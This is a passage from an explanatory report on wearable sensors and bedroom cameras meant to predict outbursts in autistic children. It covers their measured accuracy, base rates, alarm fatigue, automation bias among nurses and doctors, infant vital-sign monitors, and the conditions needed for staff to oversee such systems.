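Imbiriba's study had the largest sample of the 13 that Romani, D'Mello and colleagues (2026) reviewed in *Using Wearable Technology to Predict the Occurrence of Severe Behavior Problems*. The study enrolled 86 young people, but eight could not wear the sensor and eight left hospital before anyone could observe them. The other 70 were aged 5 to 19, and nearly half spoke little. Research staff watched them for 497 hours in 2019 and 2020, during lessons, meals, therapy and free time, and recorded 6,665 episodes: 3,983 of self-injury, 2,063 of tantrums or meltdowns, and 619 of aggression towards others. The base rate varied widely between participants. Half had no more than two episodes of self-injury, while one had 1,318.

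The main result was an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.80 for predictions three minutes ahead. AUROC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen window before an outburst than to a randomly chosen calm one, so guessing would achieve 0.5. It does not depend on the base rate or on any particular alert threshold, so 0.80 does not mean that 80% of alerts are right, though a parent could easily read it that way. The paper leaves the balance between missed outbursts and false alarms to later work with clinicians and caregivers. If the scores for calm and pre-outburst windows follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.80 allows sensitivity and specificity of about 72% each. At a base rate of 5%, about 12% of alerts would then be right, so the worked example somewhat overstates how often alerts are right.

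Even the 0.80 may overstate how well the model would perform in ordinary use. The model trained on the first four-fifths of each session and was tested on the last fifth, so the same children were in both sets. The figure was 0.77 when the model was tested on children it had not trained on. More seriously, the model's inputs included the time since the last outburst, which research staff had recorded by hand. Romani and colleagues report that, for children new to the model, the best AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.56 without this information. A nurse who saw an outburst ten minutes ago already knows that another is more likely, and the sensors seem to have added little to that.

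Newer studies have used larger models pretrained on other people's data, with mixed results. Kartha, Anderson and colleagues (2026) collected about 111 hours of recordings for *Prediction of Challenging Behaviors Associated with Profound Autism in a Classroom Setting*, from nine residents of a specialist centre, aged 10 to 21. When predicting behaviour ten minutes ahead, their model had a sensitivity of 55% and a positive predictive value of 31%, so about two alerts in three would be false. Results varied widely among the nine. For one, 49% of the model's positive predictions were right and it caught 77% of the behaviour. For another, only 6.5% of its positive predictions were right, and for a third it caught only 7% of the behaviour.

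This model would also send alerts for behaviour that may need no response. Of roughly 2,000 episodes, more than 1,200 were repetitive movements and about 100 were aggression. When the researchers used the model to predict the type of behaviour, it identified 2% of the aggression and 1% of the self-injury. A teacher who got an alert would therefore not know whether a student was about to flap his hands or hit someone.

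*Detecting Agitation Before Behavioral Escalation in Autistic Youth Through Multimodal Wearable Sensing* (2026) describes an attempt to detect the distress that comes before an outburst, based on 30 sessions with 15 autistic children aged 3 to 17. Clinicians provoked mild agitation, for example by taking away a favourite toy, and relented at the first sign of it. A model using data from motion sensors, a wrist or ankle device and a microphone reached an AUROC of 0.72 at the moment when an observer could first see or hear agitation, and 0.61 thirty seconds earlier. Most of the signal came from the microphone. For the seven children with usable data from the wrist or ankle device, a model using only that device reached 0.56. The researchers also show how much a careless test can inflate a model's score: the same model reached 0.99 when they shuffled neighbouring windows between training and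 test data.

All these researchers worked from recordings, so no caregiver acted on an alert. HealthDay's *Smartwatch cuts tantrums in children with emotional and behavioral disorders* (2025) describes a live trial of a system from the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group, with 50 children aged 3 to 7 who all had serious behaviour problems. Their families had 12 weekly sessions of parent-child interaction therapy, which coaches parents in handling difficult behaviour, and some also received alerts triggered by a watch on the child's wrist. According to the trial report, *Feasibility of Digital Augmentation of Parent-Child Interaction Therapy*, the parent's phone gave a warning between 7 am and 8 pm if the child's heart rate averaged 105 to 129 beats per minute over ten minutes. The parent was then supposed to give the child attention and use the techniques from therapy.

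The Mayo Clinic reports that severe tantrums were 11 minutes shorter on average with the alerts, about half as long as with standard therapy. This is better evidence than an AUROC because it measures what happened to the children, but it doesn't show that the watch predicted tantrums. A four-year-old who has been running could easily have a heart rate in that range, and extra attention from a parent might help whether or not a tantrum was coming. A trial that sent some parents the same number of alerts at random times could test whether the benefit came from predicting tantrums or just from the extra attention.

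### When an alert justifies acting

Whether 17% is good enough depends on what the caregiver would do next. Let p be the probability of an outburst after the alert, b the benefit of a timely response and c the cost of a needless one. A response gains b with probability p and loses c with probability 1 − p, so on average it is worth making when:

pb > (1 − p)c, which rearranges to p > c / (b + c)

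Suppose that preventing or softening an outburst does 20 units of good, and that walking over to the boy needlessly does 1 unit of harm. Walking over is then justified if the chance that the alert is right exceeds 1/21, or about 5%, so an alert that is right 17% of the time is enough. Restraining him needlessly might do 10 units of harm, because it would frighten him, risk injuring him and damage his trust in staff. The threshold for restraint is then 10/30, or about 33%, so the same alert does not justify it.

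These calculations are only as reliable as the costs assigned. At a base rate of 1%, the 4% chance after an alert falls just short of the threshold for walking over, but few nurses would decide not to go for that reason. The walk may cost less than 1 unit on a quiet evening and far more when it leaves another child alone. The formula also omits the benefit of looking at the boy, which lets the nurse revise the 17% estimate before doing anything more intrusive.

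The formula is a poor guide to restraint, even when an alert passes its threshold. If the ward set the system to alert less readily, sensitivity might fall to 50% and specificity rise to 95%. The system would then send about 73 alerts in the 1,000 windows, and 25 of them (34%) would be right, which is just enough to justify restraint by the formula. Staff who followed it would restrain the boy needlessly about twice for every outburst they correctly anticipated. A child who is sitting quietly has done nothing to warrant restraint, even if his loss is outweighed on average by a benefit that goes partly to other people.

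Weak predictions are best used to prompt responses that take little effort. If the Mayo alerts work, they may work even when most are false, because a parent loses little by giving a four-year-old extra attention. Kartha and colleagues make a similar case for classrooms, where missing an episode can lead to an injury but a false alert takes only a moment of a teacher's attention. That seems right for a single alert, but less so when a teacher gets fifty in a day.

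A caregiver should also be wary of using the system's own score as p in the formula. Kartha and colleagues trained their model on batches with only 1.5 calm windows for every window of challenging behaviour, a common remedy when the behaviour is rare. Unless the developers correct for it afterwards, a model trained this way tends to give scores that are much too high to be read as probabilities. When the display shows "70%", an outburst might follow only one time in five. The maker can check this by counting how often outbursts followed scores of about 70%, ideally for each child separately.

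### What silence is worth

In the worked example, the boy is calm in 98.7% of silent windows. But he is calm in 95% of all windows, so silence from a wristband he wasn't wearing would be right 95% of the time. With a working wristband, the chance of an outburst in a silent window falls from 5% to 1.3%. This is useful, but the 770 silent windows still contain 10 outbursts, one in five of the total. If the ward had stopped its checks during silences, staff might not have been nearby for any of them.

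Silence looks more reliable when outbursts are rarer. At a base rate of 1%, it is right 99.7% of the time, although the system still misses one outburst in five. For a ward thinking of replacing checks, sensitivity is therefore more useful than this percentage, together with the harm that a miss could do. Checks also protect children from other dangers. A nurse who opens the door might notice a girl quietly harming herself, when a wristband trained on outbursts may give no warning.

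Published figures may overstate a system's sensitivity in live use, because researchers usually discard bad recordings. Kartha and colleagues kept only data recorded while the sensor had proper contact with the skin. In the agitation study, only seven of the 15 children had data from the wrist or ankle device, since some chose not to wear it. On a ward, a loose or discarded wristband would produce no alerts, and staff could think the child was calm unless the display showed that the signal was missing. A monitoring system should report when it has no usable signal, much as Canvas Dx returns an indeterminate result. There may also be no alerts because someone has muted them or because the system's rules block them under certain conditions. The Mayo system sent no warnings after 8 pm or when the average heart rate was above 129.

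### How false alerts affect attention

The illustrative wristband produces 230 alerts in 50 hours, or one every 13 minutes. With ten such children on a ward, staff would get 46 alerts an hour, of which eight would be correct. Each walk to check on a child may be justified on its own, but staff could not make them all and still do other work. They would have to choose which alerts to ignore, and after enough false ones they might stop looking carefully at any.

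Hospitals have had this problem for years with conventional alarms, which sound when a measurement such as heart rate crosses a limit. In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) write that alarm fatigue occurs when staff face so many sounds and visual alerts that they may miss a life-threatening event. In *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms*, Joshi, van de Mortel and colleagues (2017) used video and a questionnaire to study how nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit respond to critical alarms. They describe slow and less frequent responses as the dangerous consequences of alarm fatigue.

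Observers in another neonatal unit counted 751 audible alarms in ten hours, according to *Reducing Alarm Burden in a Level IV Neonatal Intensive Care Unit*, and 564 of them came from the monitors that track vital signs. These monitors' most frequent alarms were for blood oxygen. Of those, 94% were lower priority, and two-thirds of the lower-priority alarms stopped without anyone silencing them. The stored data could not show whether the baby had recovered unaided or a nurse had moved the baby or turned up the oxygen, so these alarms can't all be assumed false. A ward that counts its software's false alerts has the same difficulty whenever a nurse may have calmed the child in time.

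Staff in busy units often fail to deal with alarms properly, though written guidance may help. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* compares how nurses in intensive care units responded to alarms before and after they received a manual on handling them. An effective response meant checking the alarm, interpreting the signs, and then either dealing with the cause or telling a doctor. Nurses responded effectively to 38.9% of alarms before the manual and 46.9% after it. In the remaining cases they silenced, ignored or switched off the alarm without investigating, or responded late.

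These findings come from intensive care, where patients are physically fragile and machines sound constantly, so the percentages may not apply to a children's psychiatric ward or a bedroom at home. But the reason people ignore alarms probably applies there too. If 4% of alerts are right, a nurse who dismisses one will be correct 96% of the time, and she will come to believe from experience that dismissing them is safe. Kartha and colleagues expect teachers who get too many false alerts to respond the same way.

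Inattention also reduces the protection the system gives. If staff came to ignore half of the alerts, true and false alike, the wristband would still detect 40 of the 50 outbursts in the example, but staff would respond in time to at most 20, or 40%. The maker could still quote a sensitivity of 80%. With the stricter threshold described above, the wristband would detect only 25 outbursts, but staff would get 73 alerts instead of 230. If they answered nearly all of them, the stricter threshold would protect the boy better.

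The best setting depends on how people respond to alerts, so nobody can find it from recordings. Romani and colleagues call for field trials that measure acceptable rates of false alarms, how much warning caregivers need and whether the alerts change their decisions. The setting may also have to differ between children. In the agitation study, the model gave high scores to many of one child's calm periods, so a stricter threshold for that child could reduce false alarms. For another child, the scores for calm and agitation overlapped almost completely, so no threshold would have worked. Staff should switch off predictions for a child like that and go back to observing the child themselves.

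### Infant monitors at home

Parents of babies face an extreme version of the base-rate problem. Many buy a sock, mat or camera marketed as able to track a sleeping baby's pulse, breathing or oxygen level and sound an alarm if something is wrong. Suppose, again for illustration, that a dangerous drop in oxygen happens on one night in 10,000, and that a monitor has a sensitivity and specificity of 99% per night. Over 10,000 nights, it would almost certainly detect the one real event, but it would give false alarms on about 100 other nights. Only about one alarm in a hundred would be correct, and a family could expect three or four false alarms a year.

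Parents should still go to the baby every time, because checking takes a minute and could save the baby's life. Taking the baby to hospital after every alarm is harder to justify, because it means tests and distress for a child who is almost always well. If the baby is breathing normally, has a good colour and wakes as usual, an emergency is much less likely than it was when the alarm went off. A baby who is limp, blue or struggling to breathe needs emergency help whatever the monitor shows.

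False reassurance is harder for parents to notice. A sock that could not detect anything would still be correctly silent on 9,999 of the 10,000 nights, so months of quiet nights are almost no evidence that it works. Parents may check the baby less often or become careless about safe sleep because the app shows green.

The FDA's *Do Not Use Unauthorized Infant Devices for Monitoring Vital Signs* (2025) warns that inaccurate alerts from unauthorised infant monitors can lead to unnecessary medical treatment, and that parents who rely too heavily on the devices may miss changes and delay care. The agency tells parents not to use these monitors and says that many products on sale are unauthorised. It does not accept that they are general wellness products, which would exempt them from its review, because they are not low risk. It also says that no monitor is a substitute for adult supervision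 or safe sleep practices.

Some monitors do have authorisation. Fierce Biotech's industry news page *Owlet Baby Care* dates the FDA's decisions on Owlet and Masimo monitors to 2023. In its reply to the warning, Owlet called its Dream Sock the first FDA-cleared infant monitor sold without a prescription and the only one then on the market. Parents can check a company's claim by searching the FDA's public databases by device name and looking for the product code QYU.

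The FDA has authorised some monitors, but none to prevent sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS), the unexplained death of a baby, usually during sleep. It knows of no evidence that any baby product now on sale reduces the risk. Parents who buy an authorised monitor should therefore put the baby to sleep as they would without one.

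## Matching reliance to how reliable the system is

A nurse who knows that only 17% of a wristband's alerts are right, and that it misses one outburst in five, still has to give each alert or silence the right weight. People often fail to do this with automated systems. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, distinguish misuse, in which people rely on automation inappropriately, from disuse, in which they reject what it can do. These correspond to over-reliance and under-reliance, and both come in degrees. For example, a nurse who still does her rounds can over-rely on a camera by looking in more briefly when the screen is green.

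According to Lee and See, when a system is too complex for people to understand completely, their trust in it guides how much they rely on it. If a nurse can't inspect the software, the child's safety depends partly on whether the nurse's trust matches how reliable the software is.

### What calibrated trust requires

Lee and See describe accurate trust in terms of calibration, resolution and specificity. Calibration is how closely trust matches the system's actual performance. When a ward's records show that fewer than two in ten alerts are right, a nurse who expects six in ten to be right trusts them too much, and one who expects almost none to be right trusts them too little.

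Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. The classroom model that Kartha and colleagues tested was right far more often for some participants than for others. A teacher who trusted it equally for every student would trust it too little for some and too much for others, even if that level of trust was sensible on average.

Trust is specific when it applies to a particular function at a particular time. A ward camera may be good at detecting that a child has left the bed but poor at measuring a restless child's pulse, so confidence in one function should not carry over to the other. Trust should also change when performance does. A software update could alter the alerts overnight, and a boy who starts a medicine that raises his heart rate may set off more false alerts.

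A caregiver can check whether her trust in the system matches its reliability by recording, for each child, whether each alert was right. A short record is a weak guide. If three of the first ten alerts are right, a 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 7% to 65%, so the system could be nearly useless or fairly good. Until she has a longer record, an estimate from the base rate and the maker's figures is a better starting point, if the maker tested the system on similar children.

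Lee and See also distinguish three things that trust can rest on: how the automation has performed, how it works, and what its designers meant it to do. Staff who know little about the first two may base their trust on the designers' purpose. For example, if a manager tells them that the cameras are there to keep patients safe, they may assume that the cameras do so.

### Automation bias and how to measure it

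*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes automation bias as following a tool's recommendation despite available information that it is wrong. A commission error is acting on a wrong recommendation, such as moving a calm boy to another room because of a false alert. An omission error is failing to notice or act on a problem because the system did not flag it. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is ignoring a tool after seeing it make mistakes.

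A nurse who responds to a false alert shows automation bias only if she could have known from the available information that it was false, for example if the boy was laughing with a friend and she moved him anyway. Information also counts as available if she could have got it by opening a door. De-Arteaga and colleagues review studies which found that time pressure and complicated tasks increase over-reliance, and that having to answer to others for a decision reduces it. A nurse alone on a busy night shift is under time pressure and has no colleague to question her decision.

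Whether people more often rely too much or too little on a system may depend on the kind of task. Researchers have mostly studied automation bias in tasks where there is a fact to discover, such as a fault in an aircraft, and algorithm aversion in predictions of what people will do, where even a good model is often wrong. If that pattern holds for monitoring, caregivers might rely too much on software that reports a child's present state, such as whether the child is asleep, and too little on software that predicts outbursts.

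Two rates are enough to measure how people respond to alerts: how often they follow wrong ones and how often they reject right ones. In an invented example, three nurses each receive 100 alerts, of which 20 are right. All three go to see the child every time, and "following" an alert means also moving the other children out of the room.

| Out of 100 alerts | Nurse A | Nurse B | Nurse C |
|---|---|---|---|
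| Right alerts followed (of 20) | 18 | 8 | 15 |
| Wrong alerts followed (of 80) | 60 | 8 | 12 |
| Rate of following wrong alerts | 75% | 10% | 15% |
| Rate of rejecting right alerts | 10% | 60% | 25% |
| Correct decisions | 38 | 80 | 83 |

Nurse A over-relies on the system and Nurse B under-relies on it, but simpler measures would not show this. A manager who counted only how often staff complied with alerts would rank Nurse A highest, because she complied with 78 out of 100. A manager who counted only correct decisions would rate B and C about the same, although B rejected 12 of the 20 correct alerts. A nurse who never moved anyone would also make 80 correct decisions.

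A more informative measure is the rate of following right alerts minus the rate of following wrong ones. The difference is 15 percentage points for A, 30 for B and 60 for C. A difference of zero would mean the nurse was no better than chance at telling right alerts from wrong ones.

A ward can calculate the same rates for periods when the system raises no alert, but under-reliance then does much less harm. If the system is right not to raise an alert and staff don't trust it, usually the only result is that a nurse checks on a child who turns out to be fine. By requiring observations, a psychiatric ward in effect deliberately chooses not to rely on the absence of alerts.

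These rates are hard to measure in ordinary care, because if a nurse calms a boy in time, the behaviour the alert predicted never happens and a correct alert looks like a false alarm. Agreement with the system also doesn't prove reliance on it, since the nurse might have acted without the alert. Researchers can solve the first problem by deliberately inserting errors, so they know which outputs are wrong, and the second by comparing people who see the output with people who don't.

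### What parents and staff say about relying on AI

In most surveys, parents accept AI as help for clinicians but do not want it to work alone. Agarwal, Salami and colleagues (2025), in *Parental and carer views on the use of AI in imaging*, surveyed 146 parents and carers in the UK in 2022 and 2023. Of these, 64% expected AI to be more accurate than doctors or nurses at finding problems on children's bone X-rays. Yet 66% would still prefer a doctor or nurse to check the scans even if AI was better, and 73% thought AI should only check human judgement. For cancer scans, 79% wanted a human check.

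Expecting AI to be more accurate than people is consistent with wanting a person to check it, as long as that person corrects more errors than they introduce. Finding out whether people do this requires experiments rather than a survey.

The sample was also unusual. Only 58 respondents described themselves as parents, and many others were grandparents, aunts or uncles. A quarter rated their knowledge of AI as advanced. Of the 82 who reported that a child in their care had broken a bone, 65 said the first reading of the X-ray had missed the fracture. That experience could easily make someone favour both a more accurate machine and a second check.

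Parents' answers about AI can change sharply with the question. For *Parents' Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Supported Pediatric Healthcare Services*, Akoglu and Simsek (2026) surveyed 71 parents in Turkey, recruited through messaging apps. Of these, 60.6% opposed using AI in hospitals, but 73.2% would accept AI robots performing procedures on children there. Similarly, 70.4% said that robots would increase their trust, but 62% said that AI in hospitals would reduce it. Four in five said they did not know enough about AI, so many were probably reacting to the images each question brought to mind.

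In *Parental Attitudes toward Artificial Intelligence-Driven Precision Medicine Technologies in Pediatric Healthcare*, Sisk, Antes and colleagues (2020) surveyed 804 American parents on how open they were to computer programs in their child's care. On a scale from 1 to 5, average openness was 3.8 for diagnosis and 3.1 for predicting future risks. Parents who gave more weight to sharing in decisions were less open overall. The survey is several years old and recruited people who do paid tasks online, but the lower figure for prediction is relevant to wristbands said to predict outbursts.

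Interviews help explain this caution, though they can't show how common it is. For *Between Hope and Skepticism*, Shamsi, Namnabati and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 parents of chronically ill children and 15 health workers in rural Iran. The parents were sceptical of AI that makes decisions by itself, while the health workers worried about privacy, workload and losing clinical authority.

Staff who work with the sickest children also express qualified trust in AI. Al-Sofyani (2025), in *Role of artificial intelligence in pediatric intensive care*, surveyed 44 people at one Saudi hospital, two-thirds of them nurses. About 77% said they would partly trust AI's decisions in paediatric intensive care, and 14% would trust them fully. But 59% were not familiar with AI at all. When someone has not used a system, their partial trust in it is a guess, and experience could raise or lower it.

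Few of these surveys cover software that monitors behaviour. The closest evidence is *Health Care Professionals' and Parents' Perspectives on the Use of AI*, for which Racine, Chow and colleagues interviewed 20 parents of premature babies and 20 staff in Toronto and London about software for monitoring infant pain. Both groups were generally positive but wanted the software to inform clinicians' decisions without replacing them.

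The staff anticipated both errors of automation bias. One feared that colleagues would dismiss a baby's pain because the machine had not detected it, even when anyone looking at the baby could tell. Others expected pain medication to be overused. A third worry was that parents would look at the monitor more than at their child, as some already did with existing alarms. Most of the 40 participants had never used the system they were discussing, and 90% of the parents had a university education.

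### Whether people act as cautiously as they say

People often report using AI cautiously. Nurses interviewed for *The Double-Edged Sword Effect of AI Application Among Clinical Nurses* said they checked AI output against other sources and kept it to low-risk tasks. First-time mothers in *Experiences of Primiparous Mothers Using ChatGPT for Breastfeeding and Infant Care* described asking the chatbot about simple matters and going to a doctor about serious ones. Lee and See recommend distinguishing between tasks in this way, but it only helps if a mother recognises which symptoms are serious.

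In an early experiment in 2024, Leslie-Miller and colleagues had parents rate texts on children's health that came from experts or from ChatGPT under an expert's supervision. Parents saw little difference in trustworthiness or accuracy, and where they did see one, they favoured ChatGPT. They were not necessarily wrong to trust the chatbot's texts, since an expert had supervised them. But the result suggests that parents cannot rely on how a text reads to tell when nobody has supervised it.

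A stricter test is to give people advice that the researchers know is wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025. Forty-four doctors, who had all completed 20 hours of AI training, had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the doctors got unaltered recommendations, and the other half got ones with deliberate errors in three of the cases.

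Diagnostic scores averaged 84.9% with unaltered advice and 73.3% with the flawed advice, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. Only half of the cases contained errors, so if the whole loss came from those cases, scores on them fell by about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants consulted the chatbot. The effect on those who read the wrong advice may therefore have been larger.

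The trial does not show how much of that loss is automation bias. The comparison group had correct advice, so doctors given wrong advice were misled and also lost useful help. A group with no AI would have separated the two effects. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review, describes a simulation with 223 health professionals that included a baseline without AI. Correct advice made accurate decisions much more likely, while wrong advice reduced accuracy to well below the baseline. The review also reports that people defer more as an output becomes harder to check. This is a concern for monitoring, where checking may mean waking a child or interpreting the behaviour of one who cannot speak.

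Experience gives only partial protection. *Augmentation or erosion?*, another review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
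|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Ten correct results in a row are weak evidence that a system is reliable. A system that is right 70% of the time would produce such a run about 3% of the time (0.7¹⁰), and one that is right 90% of the time would do so about a third of the time. A ward that sees a flawless demonstration before buying a system could become overconfident in it.

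Other evidence points towards under-reliance. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in which fifty doctors worked through up to six written cases. According to figures given in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, doctors with access to a language model had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those using only conventional resources, and the difference was not significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the conventional-resources group, so it also outperformed the doctors who used it. Those doctors may have rejected good advice, or they may have asked the model poor questions and never received it.

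Doctors do not seem to have copied AI output wholesale in at least one trial in real clinics. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compares doctors' notes from consultations with and without a chatbot. A classifier could barely tell the notes apart, and there was no significant difference in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. But the researchers did not plant errors, so the trial doesn't show what doctors would have done with bad advice.

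None of these studies compared how cautious people said they would be with how they later behaved on a children's ward. The parents answered questions about hypothetical care, and the doctors diagnosed written cases or scans with time to think. But the experiments do show that training, experience and freedom to ignore the advice are not enough to prevent serious over-reliance. A hospital should therefore not treat a nurse's sincere promise to use her judgement as proof that she will catch errors.

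### When child protection workers overrode wrong scores

The best evidence against assuming that people defer blindly to these systems comes from outside health care. De-Arteaga and colleagues studied a child protection hotline in Allegheny County in the United States, where workers decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county introduced a tool that gave each report a risk score from 1 to 20. If the score for a child's predicted risk of being removed from home reached 18, the tool marked the report as a "mandatory" investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to reject it.

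A technical fault then caused the tool to calculate some scores from wrong inputs, often by recording past events as zero. The researchers later calculated the correct scores, which gave them a natural experiment. Setting one up deliberately would have been unethical, because it would have meant misinforming people about children at risk.

Workers investigated 66% of all reports marked mandatory, but only 57% of those marked by mistake. They were better at noticing when a score was too low. Among reports with displayed scores of 11 to 15, they investigated nearly 60% of those whose score was too low and about 30% of the rest. Workers were about as likely to investigate reports that should have been mandatory even if the displayed score was more than 12 points too low.

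The workers took some account of the tool. Before it was introduced, they investigated 58% of the reports that would have qualified as mandatory, and afterwards they investigated 71%. They seem to have combined the score with what they knew from other sources.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest two likely reasons. Workers could still hear the caller's information and look up the family's records, where the missing history was recorded correctly. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. A ward nurse has comparable protection only if she can see the child herself and has practised observing children without the software. Staff who start after the cameras arrive may never get that practice.

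The result is encouraging but limited. Most of the score errors were small, and workers still investigated more than half of the wrongly marked reports. Some of those investigations may have been warranted, because the recalculated score was itself only a prediction. A hotline worker has a case file to read, while a nurse responding to an alert may have only seconds. The study shows that people can correct a faulty system when they have separate information, time and some authority, but it does not show that they will when any of these is missing.

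### Testing the remedies

General education about AI is not enough, as the doctors in Pakistan showed, although the trial had no untrained group, so it is unclear whether their 20 hours of training helped a little. Practice with known errors is a more specific approach. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year medical students attended a lecture on AI's strengths and limits, then used a chatbot during a diagnostic exercise. A ward could do something similar using recorded alerts with known outcomes, and tell staff after each decision whether they were right.

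Choosing training examples is difficult. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which people who repeatedly saw an algorithm make the same mistake came to rely on it less. A course that showed only failures could therefore teach staff to ignore the system. But a realistic mix would contain too few missed events to learn from. In the wristband example, only one silence in 77 is a missed outburst. Trainers would need to include more misses than staff will meet in practice, and tell staff that they have done so.

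Another remedy is to judge before seeing the output. A respondent in Agarwal's survey proposed that clinicians make their own diagnosis first, then look at the AI's result and review any difference. The wristband example shows why the order matters. The base rate there is 5%, and an alert multiplies the odds of an outburst by four. Suppose a nurse who has not seen the alert judges that the boy's behaviour multiplies the odds by three. If her judgement and the alert are independent evidence, the odds become 12 to 19, or a chance of about 39%. If she sees the alert first and it influences how she interprets his behaviour, part of her judgement repeats the alert, and 39% is too high.

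Making an assessment before seeing the system's output is practical for scheduled checks. A neonatal nurse can score a baby's pain before she looks at the software's score, and a psychiatric nurse can record how a girl seems before opening the tablet. It is much harder when the nurse has come because of an alert. None of the experiments above tested the order of judgement directly. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* mentions a sign of over-reliance in a study where suggestions arrived while doctors were still gathering information, but that alone does not show that the timing caused it.

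The direct evidence for showing uncertainty is better. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 AI-trained doctors again assessed six cases, this time with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which were wrong. Half the doctors also saw the chatbot's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical rating and a traffic light. The researchers averaged the ratings from three other language models. Doctors who saw this extra information scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

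The trial tested the general accuracy figure and the case-by-case rating together, so it cannot show which one helped. The case-by-case rating seems more useful, because an average accuracy figure doesn't show which cases are wrong. But the trial tested the rating under favourable conditions, because the researchers inserted the errors on purpose, and other models may detect such errors more easily than mistakes that all the models tend to make. If three systems had learned from annotators who labelled happy hand flapping as distress, all three could show a red light with high confidence for a contented child.

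A monitoring display should show caregivers where its estimate of uncertainty comes from. Adding explanations is a separate remedy that has had mixed results in experiments.

Under-reliance needs different treatment. De-Arteaga and colleagues report earlier findings that people are more willing to use an algorithm if they have some control over it. A ward could let a nurse pause a boy's outburst alerts for ten minutes while he plays football. The pause would be clearly visible to colleagues and end automatically. Fewer pointless alerts would also reduce alarm fatigue. Someone might pause alerts for convenience, so managers would have to review how staff use the control.

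*NAVIGATE-AI Nursing Framework* recommends that managers define when nurses must check AI recommendations independently, and that they track overrides and near-misses. The number of overrides means little by itself, because it doesn't separate the wrong alerts Nurse B rejected from the right ones. Managers also need to know what happened to the child after each override.

### How miscalibration harms children

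Over-reliance on a false alert can lead to needless restraint, which can then make the alert look correct. Staff who expect aggression might see a boy rocking and flapping his hands, take this for the start of an outburst and hold him. He struggles, as many frightened children would, and staff record an episode of aggression within three minutes of the alert. This looks like a success for the wristband, so the next nurse will trust it slightly more. If the maker trains the software on the ward's records, the mistake will become part of the model. To break this loop, staff should record what the child was doing before they touched him.

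The boy may also learn to hide signs of distress, because adults grab him when he shows them. Both the staff and the software would then have less evidence of his distress. In infant care, the staff whom Racine and colleagues interviewed feared the equivalent commission error, medicating a baby who is not in pain.

Staff can miss a crisis when they rely too much on the system's silence. Suppose a nurse finds a girl safe after each of hundreds of quiet intervals and gradually shortens her checks. If the girl then harms herself one night in a way the system was not built to detect, the screen will look the same as it did on the nights she was safe. A false alert brings someone to the child who can see that nothing is wrong, but staff may not discover a missed crisis until the harm is severe.

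Under-reliance harms children when caregivers give up on a system that would have helped. Suppose a child has one seizure a month at night, and a seizure band detects 90% of seizures but also gives one false alarm a week. Only about one alarm in six signals a real seizure. Exhausted parents who stop using the band lose the warning for nine seizures in ten. They may have good reasons, because broken sleep also affects how well they care for the child. But they should compare the band with whatever would replace it, which may be no overnight monitoring.

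Rejecting a useful tool can do measurable harm, although the best estimate again comes from child protection. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial, with a sample of 4,681, in which some child protection workers had an algorithm to help them allocate investigations. Access to the algorithm reduced children's hospital admissions for injury by 21% and also reduced the agency's surveillance of Black children. The workers' discussion notes suggest that the algorithm led them to focus on information that complemented its own. In simulations, workers and the algorithm together did better than full automation.

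An agency that rejected this tool after one conspicuous mistake would have given up that protection. The same reasoning applies to a monitoring system only if someone has shown that it has a comparable benefit for children, and nobody has shown this for bedroom cameras.

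## Keeping people watching the child

Hospitals that put cameras in bedrooms usually present them as an addition to the work of staff. The Lampard Inquiry's *Summary of Oxevision Comparator Trust Evidence* (2026) reports that North East London NHS Foundation Trust told its staff that the Oxevision camera system was a "safety net" between required observations, and that East London NHS Foundation Trust described an "ongoing need to guard against substitution for in-person observation". The head of patient safety at Oxevision's maker likewise told an inquest that the system was an additional tool and should not replace staff, according to BBC News' *Alert muted before teen died at unit, inquest told*.

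Parents can take comfort from this only if people really are watching their child and can catch the system's mistakes. At two hospitals in Essex they were not, and a 16-year-old girl and an 18-year-old woman died.

### Four conditions for oversight

To correct a monitoring system, people need time, skill, information and authority. A nurse with no spare time can't go to the room. Without training, she may not know that an amber square on the tablet means the patient is in the bathroom. If the tablet has lost its connection, even an expert gets no alert. A nurse who can see that the ward is unsafe may not have the authority to call in more staff or stop using the system.

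Plenty of one condition does not make up for a lack of another. Suppose each of the four holds on 80% of the occasions when the system makes a mistake. If they are independent, all four hold on only 41% of those occasions (0.8⁴). On a real ward they probably aren't independent, because a staff shortage leaves people less time and also brings in temporary workers who don't know the system. Failures would then cluster, so oversight might work on most shifts and hardly exist on the worst ones. A manager who inspects the ward on a well-staffed morning would miss this.

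### How the bedroom camera works

Oxevision, now called LIO, lights the bedroom with two infrared lamps so the camera can film in the dark. Oxford Health warns patients that they may notice a red glow from the lamps, which does not mean anyone is looking. The camera runs continuously while the system is on, but staff normally see only a coloured tile for each room.

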